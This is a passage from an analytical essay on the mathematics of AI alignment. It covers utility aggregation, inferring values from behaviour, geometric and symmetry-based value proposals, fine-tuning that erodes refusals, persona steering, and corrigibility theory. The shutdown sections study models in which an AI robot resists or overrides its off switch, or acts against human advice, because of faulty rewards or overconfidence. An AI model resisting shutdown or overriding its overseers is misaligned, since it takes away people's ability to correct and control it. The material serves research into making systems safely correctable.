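It follows that we can choose a utility function uᵢ for each person i so that each person's ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of their own uᵢ, and the overall ranking orders them by the expected value of u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

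The addition comes from the treatment of risk, not from an assumption that well-being adds up. By the Pareto condition, two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so the overall value of a lottery depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the overall value is also halfway between the two overall values. The only functions that preserve all such mixtures are weighted sums plus a constant. We can absorb the weights into the scales of the individual utility functions, because those scales were arbitrary.

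Renaming the symbols confirms this. If the "people" are rooms in an office building, and we rank lotteries for each room by its expected electricity use and overall by the whole building's expected use, then all three assumptions and the conclusion hold.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's uᵢ are not well-being. Suppose we have a measure of well-being, w, and each person ranks lotteries by the expected square root of w. Each person then finds a guaranteed 25 as good as an even chance of 100 or 0, since √25 = 5 and half of √100 is also 5. Here, uᵢ is the square root of well-being. Two people now face a choice between an outcome that gives one of them 100 and the other 0, and an outcome that gives them 36 each.

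| | (100, 0) | (36, 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 100 | 72 |
| Total utility | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A utilitarian who adds up well-being chooses (100, 0), while the theorem's sum is higher for (36, 36). Adding up square roots gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. So if w is the right measure, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism, which is a rival of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report Sen's verdict that the result remained "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, and that those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it.

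Harsanyi replied by asking what we gain by refusing to call these utilities welfare, if Sen agrees that we should choose the policy with the highest sum of them. He called the refusal a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that he missed Sen's point, but the example gives him some support. Suppose the two people could either each get 36 for certain or toss a coin to decide who gets 100 and who gets 0. Each has an expected utility of 6 from the certain 36 and 5 from the coin toss, so both are better off with the certain 36. A planner who maximises total w would still choose the coin toss, because its total is always 100 rather than 72. Anyone who adds up w must therefore sometimes override everyone's preference, or else deny that people's rankings of lotteries show what is good for them.

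The deeper reply is to question w itself. The philosopher John Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another, beyond the idea that it is better. Greaves develops this doubt into a theory about words, using the example of movers with cubic packages. One mover asks whether a package that is "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. The question has no answer until someone decides whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Similarly, she argues, "well-being" as the early utilitarians used it did not refer to one particular numerical scale, and Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by using the scale that lotteries provide. She also says that if some other scale had been the right one all along, his theorem would have shown utilitarianism to be false.

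Greaves also limits how an author may redefine a term. An author cannot define "the eradication of poverty" as owning a particle accelerator of a certain energy and then claim that poverty has been eradicated. A new definition must make the old meaning more precise without abandoning it. The debate remains unsettled. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but still finds it inadequate on normative grounds.

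The dispute has a practical consequence for AI designers, whoever is right. The theorem supports adding up numbers derived from people's rankings of lotteries. Suppose a designer instead asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 100, adds up the ratings, and cites Harsanyi as the justification. The designer is using "utility" for both the ratings and the lottery-based numbers, but the proof covers only the latter. If the ratings behave like w in the example, the machine will choose (100, 0), even though the sum of the lottery-based numbers is higher for (36, 36).

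The three assumptions also don't determine how much each person counts. An overall ranking that maximises 1,000·u₁ + u₂ satisfies all three, even though the first person counts a thousand times as much as the second, and we can turn it into a plain sum by multiplying the first person's scale by 1,000. For this reason, Weymark (2012, first published in 1991) describes the theorems as axiomatising "weighted utilitarian" rules in the chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, and Greaves accepts the criticism. Equal treatment requires an additional axiom and a way to compare one person's gains with another's. If an alignment proposal cites Harsanyi without explaining where its weights come from, we can't tell whether it serves everyone or mostly its owner.

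### Can a machine learn the values by watching people?

Many proposals have the machine infer V from what people do instead of writing it down, in the hope that the machine will find the interpretation itself. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, examines this hope by representing a person as a reward R and a planner p. The reward assigns a number to what the person does or brings about, and the planner turns any reward into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner picks the actions with the most reward, while a human planner's choices are also affected by forgetting, habits and mistakes. The machine observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer R from it.

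Consider Omar, who smokes every evening, and suppose for simplicity that he has two options, smoking and abstaining. At least three explanations fit:

- R gives smoking 1 and abstaining 0, and Omar is rational, so he takes the option with the most reward.
- R gives smoking 0 and abstaining 1, and Omar is anti-rational, so he takes the option with the least reward.
- R gives both options 0, and Omar smokes because his planner makes him smoke whatever the reward.

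Most people would offer a fourth explanation, which is that Omar would rather be healthy and plans sensibly in most of his life, but is addicted. A machine designed to help Omar should buy him cigarettes if he is rational, but hide them if he is addicted. If he is anti-rational, it should also hide his food, because he eats every day and the same reasoning would imply that he wants to starve.

More observation cannot settle the matter, because any behaviour is rational under some reward R, just as every agent in the toy example fitted some V. Even a complete record of what Omar would do in every possible situation fits a rational agent with reward R, an anti-rational agent with reward −R, and an agent with no preferences at all. Omar's statements, such as that he wants to quit, are also behaviour, so each explanation can accommodate them.

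A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward, and show that this does not help:

1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be turned into a program for the behaviour by adding one instruction, "run the planner on the reward". So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
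2. The strange explanations come close to that minimum. To write down the rational one, we take the program for the behaviour, give a reward of 1 for doing what it prescribes and 0 for anything else, and add a maximiser. The anti-rational one needs two minus signs more. The one without preferences needs only the program.
3. The strange explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation could be.

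There is also a less formal argument that the true explanation is probably longer, because it has to record which of Omar's actions are mistakes, and his behaviour does not contain that information. The theorem compares lengths only up to a fixed number of lines, so a cleverly chosen programming language might favour the true explanation. But someone would need a reason to choose that language, and Omar's behaviour could not provide one.

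People usually work out what others want well enough to live together, but they rely on assumptions to do so, for example that someone who swears after dropping a cup did not mean to drop it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and conclude that a learning machine needs some too. A machine could still learn human values from behaviour, but a claim that it did so "from data alone" omits a premise, and the guarantee can be no more reliable than that premise.

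### What remains open once the planner is fixed

Later work mostly fixes a planner and asks how much of the reward the data then determine, which researchers call partial identifiability. The answer depends heavily on the planner. If people always choose the better of two outcomes, their choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Developers who train language models on human ratings often assume some noise instead. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B is

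1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))),

where u is the value of an answer and β measures how reliably raters pick the better one. Suppose raters choose A 73% of the time. Then β times the difference in value is about 1. The difference could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with noisier raters and β = 0.1. It could also be −1 with β = −1, in which case A is worse and the raters tend to pick the worse answer. That is Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agent again, and the developer excludes it by assuming that β is positive. The assumption is a sensible one, but no quantity of ratings could have established it.

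The formula also assumes that all raters share one u. Suppose ten people compare two policies, and each always chooses the one that is better for them. Six people gain 1 unit each from policy A, and four lose 10 each. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted u ranks A higher, although the ten people together lose 34 units. The ratings don't show this loss because each comparison records only which policy someone preferred, not how much they preferred it.

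Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Suppose we infer a delivery robot's reward from the routes it takes from a depot to a shop. We can assign every place an arbitrary height and add the height gained in each move to the reward for that move. On every route, these additions sum to the shop's height minus the depot's, so the best route stays the best. We can't tell from the routes which reward is the true one, but we don't need to know that to choose routes to the shop. If we then use the learned reward to choose between delivering the parcels to the shop and tipping them into the river, the arbitrary heights can determine which option gets the higher reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) works out which changes to a reward various kinds of data leave open, and which uses of the reward those changes affect.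 Anyone who claims that a system has "identified" human values should therefore also specify what the system will use them for.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, reach a conclusion close to Armstrong and Mindermann's by argument rather than proof. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. A record of choices also includes impulse purchases, fads and addictions, and nothing in it separates these from values. Economists have tried to clean up the record by leaving out choices people make under the influence of addiction, or by asking what people would choose with full information. But somebody has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice and what counts as full information, and Edelman and colleagues point out that preferences don't provide the answers. Deciding which questions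 to ask people also takes judgement. To find out whether someone values integrity, we must already know that telling the truth when a lie would be kinder is a test of it.

They propose "thick" models of value, which would also represent why someone holds a value and how it relates to their other values and to shared norms. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. The renaming test applies here too. A field called `reason` represents a person's reasons only if something outside the data structure, such as the person's own endorsement on reflection, determines its contents. The utility paper in the previous section had a field called `humanPrefs`, but its deference condition was reversed.

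### What "value" stands for in alignment research

Papers on aligning language models seldom make any of this explicit. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) answered a fixed list of questions about each of 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. 82% use preferences as a proxy for values, and 9% use principles. The technical method involves maximising a utility function in 87% of the papers, and 91% do not specify which people's values the system should follow.

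The 82% figure does not describe all alignment research, least of all the formal kind, because the sample is weighted toward preference learning. Smart and colleagues drew it from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite four influential papers, among them *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The finding about definitions is also uncertain. Two readers judged each paper, and they agreed on whether it defines value 75% of the time. They would have agreed about 67% of the time if each had answered "no" at random in 79% of cases. Agreement on whether a paper relies on preferences or principles was better, at about 86%. Even a rough figure for missing definitions is striking, though, because the sample excludes papers that mention value alignment only in passing.

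*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), one of the four starting papers, does better in a single sentence, which says that its procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and OpenAI's researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". If we rename the paper's reward function G0034, we can still tell from that sentence that it stands for the answers those people said they preferred.

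## What can a geometry or symmetry of values guarantee?

Some researchers hope that the shape of a space can provide guarantees about values that ratings and surveys do not. They treat texts, actions or a model's internal states as points and look for distances, curves or symmetries that would separate good points from bad ones. A symmetry is a change that leaves something as it was, such as a quarter turn of a square. Symmetries are appealing because one that a designer has built into a model holds for every input, even those far from the model's training examples.

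### Moral gauge theory and the sign test

*Moral gauge theory*, a 2025 forum post that its author labels speculative, applies this idea to the reward functions that developers fit to human ratings. Raters disagree about morality, and averaging their scores gives no assurance about situations unlike the ones they rated. The author proposes giving each text x a moral score φ(x), and choosing the scores that minimise the total, over all texts, of

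½(∇φ)² + P(φ).

The first term is large where texts with similar meanings get very different scores. The second encodes moral principles. Physicists call such a total an action and derive the laws of motion from it.

Different moral frameworks score the same text differently. The author suggests treating a switch of framework like a change of coordinates, which multiplies φ(x) by a factor that may vary from text to text. Physicists call this a gauge transformation. They add a second field, the gauge field, that tracks the factors so that they can compare values at different points. Some quantities are the same in every framework, and the author suggests that these could encode "genuine coordinate-independent moral truth".

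In the established physics of electromagnetism, φ is a complex number, and a gauge transformation rotates it without changing its squared size |φ|². The post assumes that moral frameworks are related in the same way, so that a utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about a lie are describing one fact in two coordinate systems. Many utilitarians and Kantians would reject that. The post links physics to ethics by analogy, suggesting that because statisticians and physicists minimise similar expressions, good moral practice may have the same form as good reasoning. It does not specify the group of transformations, and its author is unsure how to implement the idea and grants that no measurement shows which moral symmetries are correct.

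Even if those gaps were filled, a symmetry could not distinguish a value function from its negative. Let V be a value function that no transformation g in some group can change, so that V(g(x)) = V(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by −1 gives −V(g(x)) = −V(x), so −V has the same symmetry. Any constant function has it too. We can call this the sign test: if a proposal's conditions on V are all symmetries, −V also satisfies them.

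Impartiality, for example, can be written as a symmetry in which swapping two people leaves the value of an outcome unchanged. The sum of Ana's and Ben's well-being, V, has this symmetry, and requiring it usefully rules out counting Ana twice. It does not rule out −V, which is highest when both are miserable, or an agent that finds every outcome equally good. Excluding those requires a premise that is not a symmetry, such as Harsanyi's condition that what is better for everyone is better overall. Armstrong and Mindermann showed a similar gap in inferring values from behaviour, since values can't be told apart from their opposites by behaviour alone.

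Moral gauge theory fares worse here than most symmetries. In its electromagnetic version, half a turn multiplies φ by −1, so texts that score 5 and −5 both have |φ|² = 25. This invariant measures how strong a moral verdict is, but not whether it is praise or blame. With the gauge field, we could still find out whether two texts lie on the same side, but no invariant can reveal which side is good, because the symmetry allows every score to be flipped at once. The term P is restricted in the same way, since it must depend only on |φ| to respect the symmetry.

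The author also hopes for conservation laws. By Emmy Noether's theorem, each continuous symmetry of a system governed by an action gives a quantity that stays constant. Something similar happens in neural networks. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v. Doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged. If we train the network in very small steps, u² and v² change at the same rate, so u² − v² keeps its initial value. This holds for any training data, whether we train the network to help people or to cheat them. A conservation law keeps a quantity at its initial value, so a conserved "moral charge" could start out bad and stay bad.

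The post offers two cases in which invariance helped a machine generalise, and both are weaker than they look. One is invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to stop an image classifier from recognising cows by the grass behind them. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that the method can fail catastrophically unless the new data sufficiently resemble the training data, even though it was designed for data that differ. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) found that the method's practical form can miss the natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training.

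The other case is a small network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock, representing each number as an angle. Turning every angle by the same amount changes the network's answers, although the author argues that it doesn't. On a clock, 3 + 4 = 7, but moving every number on by an hour gives 4 + 5 = 8, which is false. Turning both inputs by an angle turns their sum by that angle twice, but the calculation in the post turns it only once.

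### Alignment as a geometric invariant

Stewart Barteau (2026) asks the narrower question of whether, and under what conditions, someone could build a system whose alignment is a geometric invariant of its architecture instead of a property added by training. The paper points out a parallel between two results, acknowledges that their mathematical settings differ, and proposes three testable conditions that would have to hold for the analogy to work. It does not claim to resolve alignment.

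One of the two results is Barteau's own and concerns the golden ratio (about 1.618). Someone walking round a circular track of length 1 in steps of 2/5 lands on the starting point after five steps, but with steps of the golden ratio they never do, and they stay unusually far from doing so. Barteau argues that if a system on a torus (the surface of a doughnut) treats all points and directions alike and keeps iterating, the geometry forces its step to be the golden ratio, without any optimisation.

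But steps of √2 also treat every point of the track alike, so symmetry alone doesn't exclude them. To single out the golden ratio, we must also require near-returns to be as rare as possible, which is a kind of optimisation. Even then, the best step length depends on how we measure near-returns. By the usual long-run measure, which goes back to the mathematician Adolf Hurwitz, infinitely many other step lengths tie with the golden ratio, including 0.2764…, which is 1/(2 + φ), where φ is the golden ratio.

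Barteau also designed a model, the Toroidal Isotropic Transformer, to make the conditions testable. Barteau reports four confirmed predictions, all about the golden ratio, such as that the gaps between landing points come in exactly three lengths. None is about how a model responds to requests for help. The proposal therefore contains theorems about rotations and an analogy with alignment, but nothing yet that connects them.

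The word "alignment" can hide such a gap. *Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) proves that alignment in deep networks has a canonical geometric form. The paper uses "alignment" to mean the tendency of neighbouring layers' weight matrices to develop compatible orientations, which has nothing to do with values.

The second result in Barteau's parallel comes closer to the usual meaning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower task, and it often weakens a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain this with three conditions:

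- A few directions in the space of the model's weights affect the safe behaviour strongly, and the rest hardly at all.
- Fine-tuning starts out almost at right angles to those few directions, so it looks safe.
- The curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards them.

If the path bends, the movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. The damage should therefore grow with t⁴ early in training, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

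The two theorems behind this law do not quite prove it as stated. The first theorem's lower bound on the damage subtracts an error on the order of the cube of the distance moved. Early in training that distance is proportional to t, so the error is of order t³. At t = 0.01, t³ is a hundred times larger than t⁴, so the error could outweigh the t⁴ effect. The true error may well be smaller, because training starts in directions that hardly matter to the safe behaviour, but a proof of the law has to show that.

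Springer and colleagues define "alignment" in these theorems as the log probability that the model gives the responses in a reference set chosen by the developer. This definition is clear, and it fails the sign test, as it should, because the theorems describe how trained behaviour decays, whether that behaviour is good or bad. If the reference set consisted of recipes for poison, the same theorems would show that fine-tuning makes the model less likely to give them.

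The experiments support part of the account. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another model rate their replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 maths problems raised the score from 1.24 to 3.42 for a Qwen model, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for a LLaMA model. A measure of how far the weights had moved into the sensitive directions mostly separated dangerous datasets from benign ones, but not clearly under LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Two LoRA runs on benign data left LLaMA's score at 1.10, slightly below where it started, although the paper describes the increase in harmfulness as universal. Springer and colleagues did not measure the bending, on which the theorem depends, because doing so would have taken too much computation. They therefore have a conditional theorem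 and some evidence for one of its conditions, which is not enough to establish their conclusion that fragility is intrinsic to gradient descent. Barteau draws the parallel as if that conclusion were established.

### A curved space that makes harm costly

A language model represents each token as a point in a space with many dimensions. In *DRM-Transformer*, a 2026 post on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, Felipe Maya Muniz argues that this space is "morally neutral" because it is flat. Moving from curing cancer to creating a bioweapon is no harder than any other move, he says, so the geometry does nothing to hinder it once someone removes the safety training.

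His alternative changes attention, the step in which a model works out how much each token should influence the others. An ordinary transformer compares tokens by multiplying their vectors. Muniz's design uses the length of the path between them in a curved space, with the metric

G(x) = I + U(x)U(x)ᵀ.

A metric is a rule for measuring small steps. Under this one, the squared length of a step d is |d|² + |Uᵀd|², so steps in the directions given by U become longer. If U is (3, 0) at some point, a step of 1 along the first axis has length √10, about 3.2, while a step of 1 along the second axis still has length 1. The design also includes fixed reference points, called anchors, with names such as "truth", "safety" and "ignorance". It is meant to force the model to process its input more finely where the risk is greatest.

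It is easy to prove that the formula always gives a valid metric and never makes a path shorter than it would be in flat space. But training sets U, and no term in the formula represents harm; "moral friction" and "gravity" are analogies. Muniz assumes that the long paths will end up around dangerous content, but they might end up around rare languages. McDermott's renaming test is also relevant to the anchors. The later post, *[Continuation] DRM Transformer*, unintentionally shows why, because resolution rises as a token moves far from the anchors, and "ignorance" is one of them.

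A metric also cannot resist movement in only one direction, however the model is trained. Reversing a step turns d into −d and leaves its length unchanged, so every path has the same length in both directions. If the geometry makes it hard to move from helping to harming, it makes it equally hard to move back. Making only one direction harder requires something besides a metric, such as a slope, and someone has to choose which direction is downhill.

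Muniz acknowledges in the later post that the design "does not solve alignment" and that its safety implications are not validated. The experiments so far concern the shape of a model's representation space. By one count, that space had 14 loops in a model with 1 million parameters. In a model with about 3.5 million, it came close to a torus but did not hold that shape stably. A more relevant experiment would train a flat model and a curved one of the same size on the same data, then compare how often each produces harmful text after its safety training is removed.

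### The units test, and how to earn a scale

Any proposal in which a system is safe because it stays close to something good also faces a problem of units. Suppose we plot assistants by their false statements and insults per 100 replies. A faultless assistant A is at (0, 0), assistant B, with one false statement and no insults, is at (1, 0), and assistant C, with no false statements and two insults, is at (0, 2). B is closer to A, at distance 1 against 2. If we instead count insults per 25 replies, C moves to (0, 0.5) and is now closer than B, although neither assistant has changed its behaviour. "Close to good" is therefore meaningful here only once someone has justified how many false statements should count as much as one insult.

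Inside a transformer, many of the units are arbitrary in this way. François and Ravera (2026) note in *Toward manifest relationality in transformers via symmetry reduction* that these models contain substantial redundancy from their internal coordinates. For example, ordinary attention multiplies a "query" vector by a "key" vector. If we double every query and halve every key, the model gives exactly the same outputs, but the distances between queries double. The I in Muniz's formula gives every original coordinate equal weight, and that choice needs to be justified.

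Some geometries are chosen for a good reason. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance on a model's outputs to define one on its inputs, so that two inputs are close if the model responds to them in nearly the same way. Springer and colleagues likewise measure damage by the change in the model's output probabilities. Both are justified as measures of how much a model's responses change, but they don't measure which responses are better.

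Psychologists and physicists have long asked when a number counts as a measurement. The classic answer is the representational theory of measurement, which David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky formalised in a 1971 treatise. According to IEEE's *Measurement Theory*, a procedure counts as measurement under this theory only if one can prove that the observed relations can be mapped to numbers in a way that preserves them. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, add that the mapping should be "reasonably unique". Constructing a scale therefore takes three steps, which the length of rods illustrates.

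1. **Observable comparisons.** We lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and we can join rods end to end.
2. **A representation theorem.** If the comparisons meet certain conditions, we can assign each rod a number so that longer rods get larger numbers and joined rods get the sum. One condition is that "longer than" is transitive.
3. **A uniqueness theorem.** Any two such assignments differ only by a constant factor, as metres and feet do. So "twice as long" is true in every unit or in none.

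Weaker observations support only weaker scales. The Mohs scale of hardness is based on which minerals scratch which, so it only ranks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mentions that other tests of hardness do support ratios. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* explains that, on the everyday temperature scales, it is not meaningful to call one day "n times as warm" as another. The ratio depends on the scale, since 20 is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

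Preferences fit the same scheme. *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) introduces it with an agent who ranks a finite list of items. This ranking gives an order, as scratch tests do for minerals. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses rankings of lotteries, which give an interval scale, like Celsius.

A geometry of values would require comparisons of differences. For example, researchers might ask people whether breaking a promise differs more from stealing than a lie does from flattery. They would need to report whom they asked and whether the same people gave the same answers a month later.

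The representation theorem would then set conditions that people's answers could fail to meet. If people judge four acts to be equally different from one another, no two-dimensional map can represent their judgements, because at most three points in a plane can all be equally far apart. But the number of dimensions has to be fixed in advance. With 200 acts and 199 dimensions, we can place all the acts at equal distances and then nudge them slightly until the distances match any ranking of the differences. Language models often use thousands of dimensions, so the claim that such a space can hold the geometry of people's judgements about 200 acts is vacuous, much like the claims about structure that Newman objected to.

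To make the map unique, the answers would have to rule out every change except moving, turning, mirroring or resizing the whole map. "Nearer to A" would then mean the same on every permissible map. If the answers still allowed someone to stretch one axis on its own, the units test would apply again. A finished map would show how much acts differ but not which are better, so people would also have to judge that. None of the three proposals reports even comparisons of how much acts differ.

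### What symmetry and geometry do deliver

When a designer builds a symmetry into a network, the resulting guarantee is real. Chemists use networks whose predicted energy for a molecule cannot change when the molecule turns in space. There are uses closer to alignment. Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and the judge may favour whichever it reads first. Let f(a, b) be its score for a over b when a comes first, and use

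J(a, b) = f(a, b) − f(b, a)

instead. Then J(b, a) = −J(a, b), so the order of the answers cannot affect the verdict. The proof takes one line. It holds for any weights and for answers that nobody has seen before, and it carries over to the running system as long as f gives the same score each time for the same input. It covers the order of the answers and nothing else. A judge that always prefers the worse answer satisfies it too.

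Researchers have also used geometry to find things they can test. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it writes. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and demon, with 1,200 replies per role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies in which the model had played the part, then found the line along which these averages differed most. In all three models, theatrical and fantastical characters lay at one end, and reviewers and consultants lay at the other, near the default assistant. The method doesn't determine which end is which, so the researchers had to inspect the roles to find out. For most of their experiments, they used a closely related direction, the average for the default assistant minus the average for the roles, which they called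 the Assistant Axis.

They then intervened, and the interventions could have failed. Prompts that cast the model as a villain got harmful replies between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end reduced that rate significantly. In a subtler version, which Lu and colleagues call activation capping, the system acts only when the activation h falls below a threshold τ along the axis v:

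h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. In the two models tested, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. It also improved several long conversations in which an uncapped model began to encourage a user's delusions or isolation.

This is better evidence about values in a model than any of the three proposals offers, and it also contains a small theorem. If v has length 1, the formula raises h's position along the axis to exactly τ when it is below τ, and otherwise leaves h unchanged. So after capping, the position is at least τ at that layer for every possible input. The theorem guarantees only this position, while the 60% was measured on a particular set of prompts and describes what tends to happen to harmful replies when the position stays high.

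A model's position on the axis only partly predicts how well it behaves. Lu and colleagues found that position correlated with the rate of harmful replies a turn later at between 0.39 and 0.52, explaining roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The "angel" and "demon" characters lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon does more harm. The axis measures resemblance to the character that the developer trained, so if a developer trained a malicious default, the axis would point towards malice. Lu and colleagues also call their assumption that the assistant corresponds to a straight line "likely flawed", and they tested no frontier models.

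A model may also represent a moral distinction without acting on it, as Waldner (2025) stresses in the research agenda for a "moral problem space" in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*. Anyone who proposes that a model has an intrinsic ethical axis would therefore have to at least find the direction, shift the model's activations along it, and count what changes, as Lu and colleagues did. To turn the result into a guarantee, they would have to prove that no input can produce a harmful reply while the coordinate stays above the threshold. That statement is false for the Assistant Axis, because about two in five of the harmful replies still occurred with the cap in place.

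## Can any real agent and any real human meet the assumptions?

Even if a theorem's symbols refer to the right things, it protects people only if a real agent and a real person meet its assumptions. Theorems about shutdown are a good test case because they don't require a full account of human values. They concern corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown by their overseers. An agent can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, because whatever its goal, it will usually achieve less of it once it is off.

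### A robot that defers because it is unsure

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how a robot's own objective could give it a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and probability 0.4 to it being worth −10.

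- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action when it would do harm.

So the robot defers, although nobody programmed it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly.

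Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which exceeds 2 only while e is below 0.4. For a robot that gives the action a probability p of being good, with p at least 0.5, the same calculation yields the condition e < 1 − p. The person has to be wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 90% sure of its action tolerates an error rate of up to 10%, and one that is 99% sure tolerates up to 1%.

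A robot that is certain of +10 values acting at 10 and deferring at 10(1 − e), so it overrides anyone who ever errs, even once in a thousand decisions. If the true odds are still 0.6 and 0.4, the person then gets 2 on average instead of almost 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of this result. They don't think overriding is always wrong, though, since a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

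Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain asks so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful. The assumed pattern of human error also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, but someone who has to approve 5,000 lines of code may err just as often when a great deal is at stake, because it is hard to see what the code does. Their game also makes the person the robot's only source of information. They point out that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

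### When the robot is wrong about what it is unsure of

The theorem also assumes that the robot's uncertainty is of the right kind. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes games that violate this assumption. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the simplest of Carey's games, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which and advises the robot. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the robot's reward function, so that the robot values the bad case at +54.

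The faulty robot is unsure which case it is in, just as the theory recommends. It thinks that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, though, and both are more than 1, so no advice can change its choice. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because a faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. Hard-coding the robot to obey helps because people can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that starts the risky one, which yields 0.9 on average. This works until the robot finds a route on which nobody can press the button. Carey then tried adjusting the rewards. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button slightly lowers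 its reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises its reward.

Smitha Milli and three of the four researchers behind the off-switch game had already proposed a safeguard against faulty models. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the person's orders. If the model fails this check, the robot defers from then on. Carey replies that the check relies on the same faulty software. Suppose the robot can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. Its predictions will look perfect during the trial, and afterward it will keep choosing the worse action, so it will never shut down if shutting down is the better one.

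Both sides accept the theorem. Carey agrees that it applies if the designers have made no errors in the prior (the robot's starting probabilities) or the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that an overconfident agent would be difficult to correct, and they left misspecified models to future work. A later survey of research directions, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), accepts Carey's point. The disagreement is about which assumptions a shutdown mechanism should need. Carey wants the system to have a small, verified module that can override the rest even when the rest is badly wrong, and to have no incentive to remove that module. Engineers could plausibly check such a module line by line, which they can't do for a prior over everything people might value.

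### Nayebi's five ordered goals

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a more direct route and rewards the agent for deferring. The paper starts from conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015: a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task. Nayebi proves that an agent with one ordinary reward function can't meet all of them in every environment of a certain kind, and so gives the agent five separate scores, called heads:

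1. Deference is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. Switch access is a penalty for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
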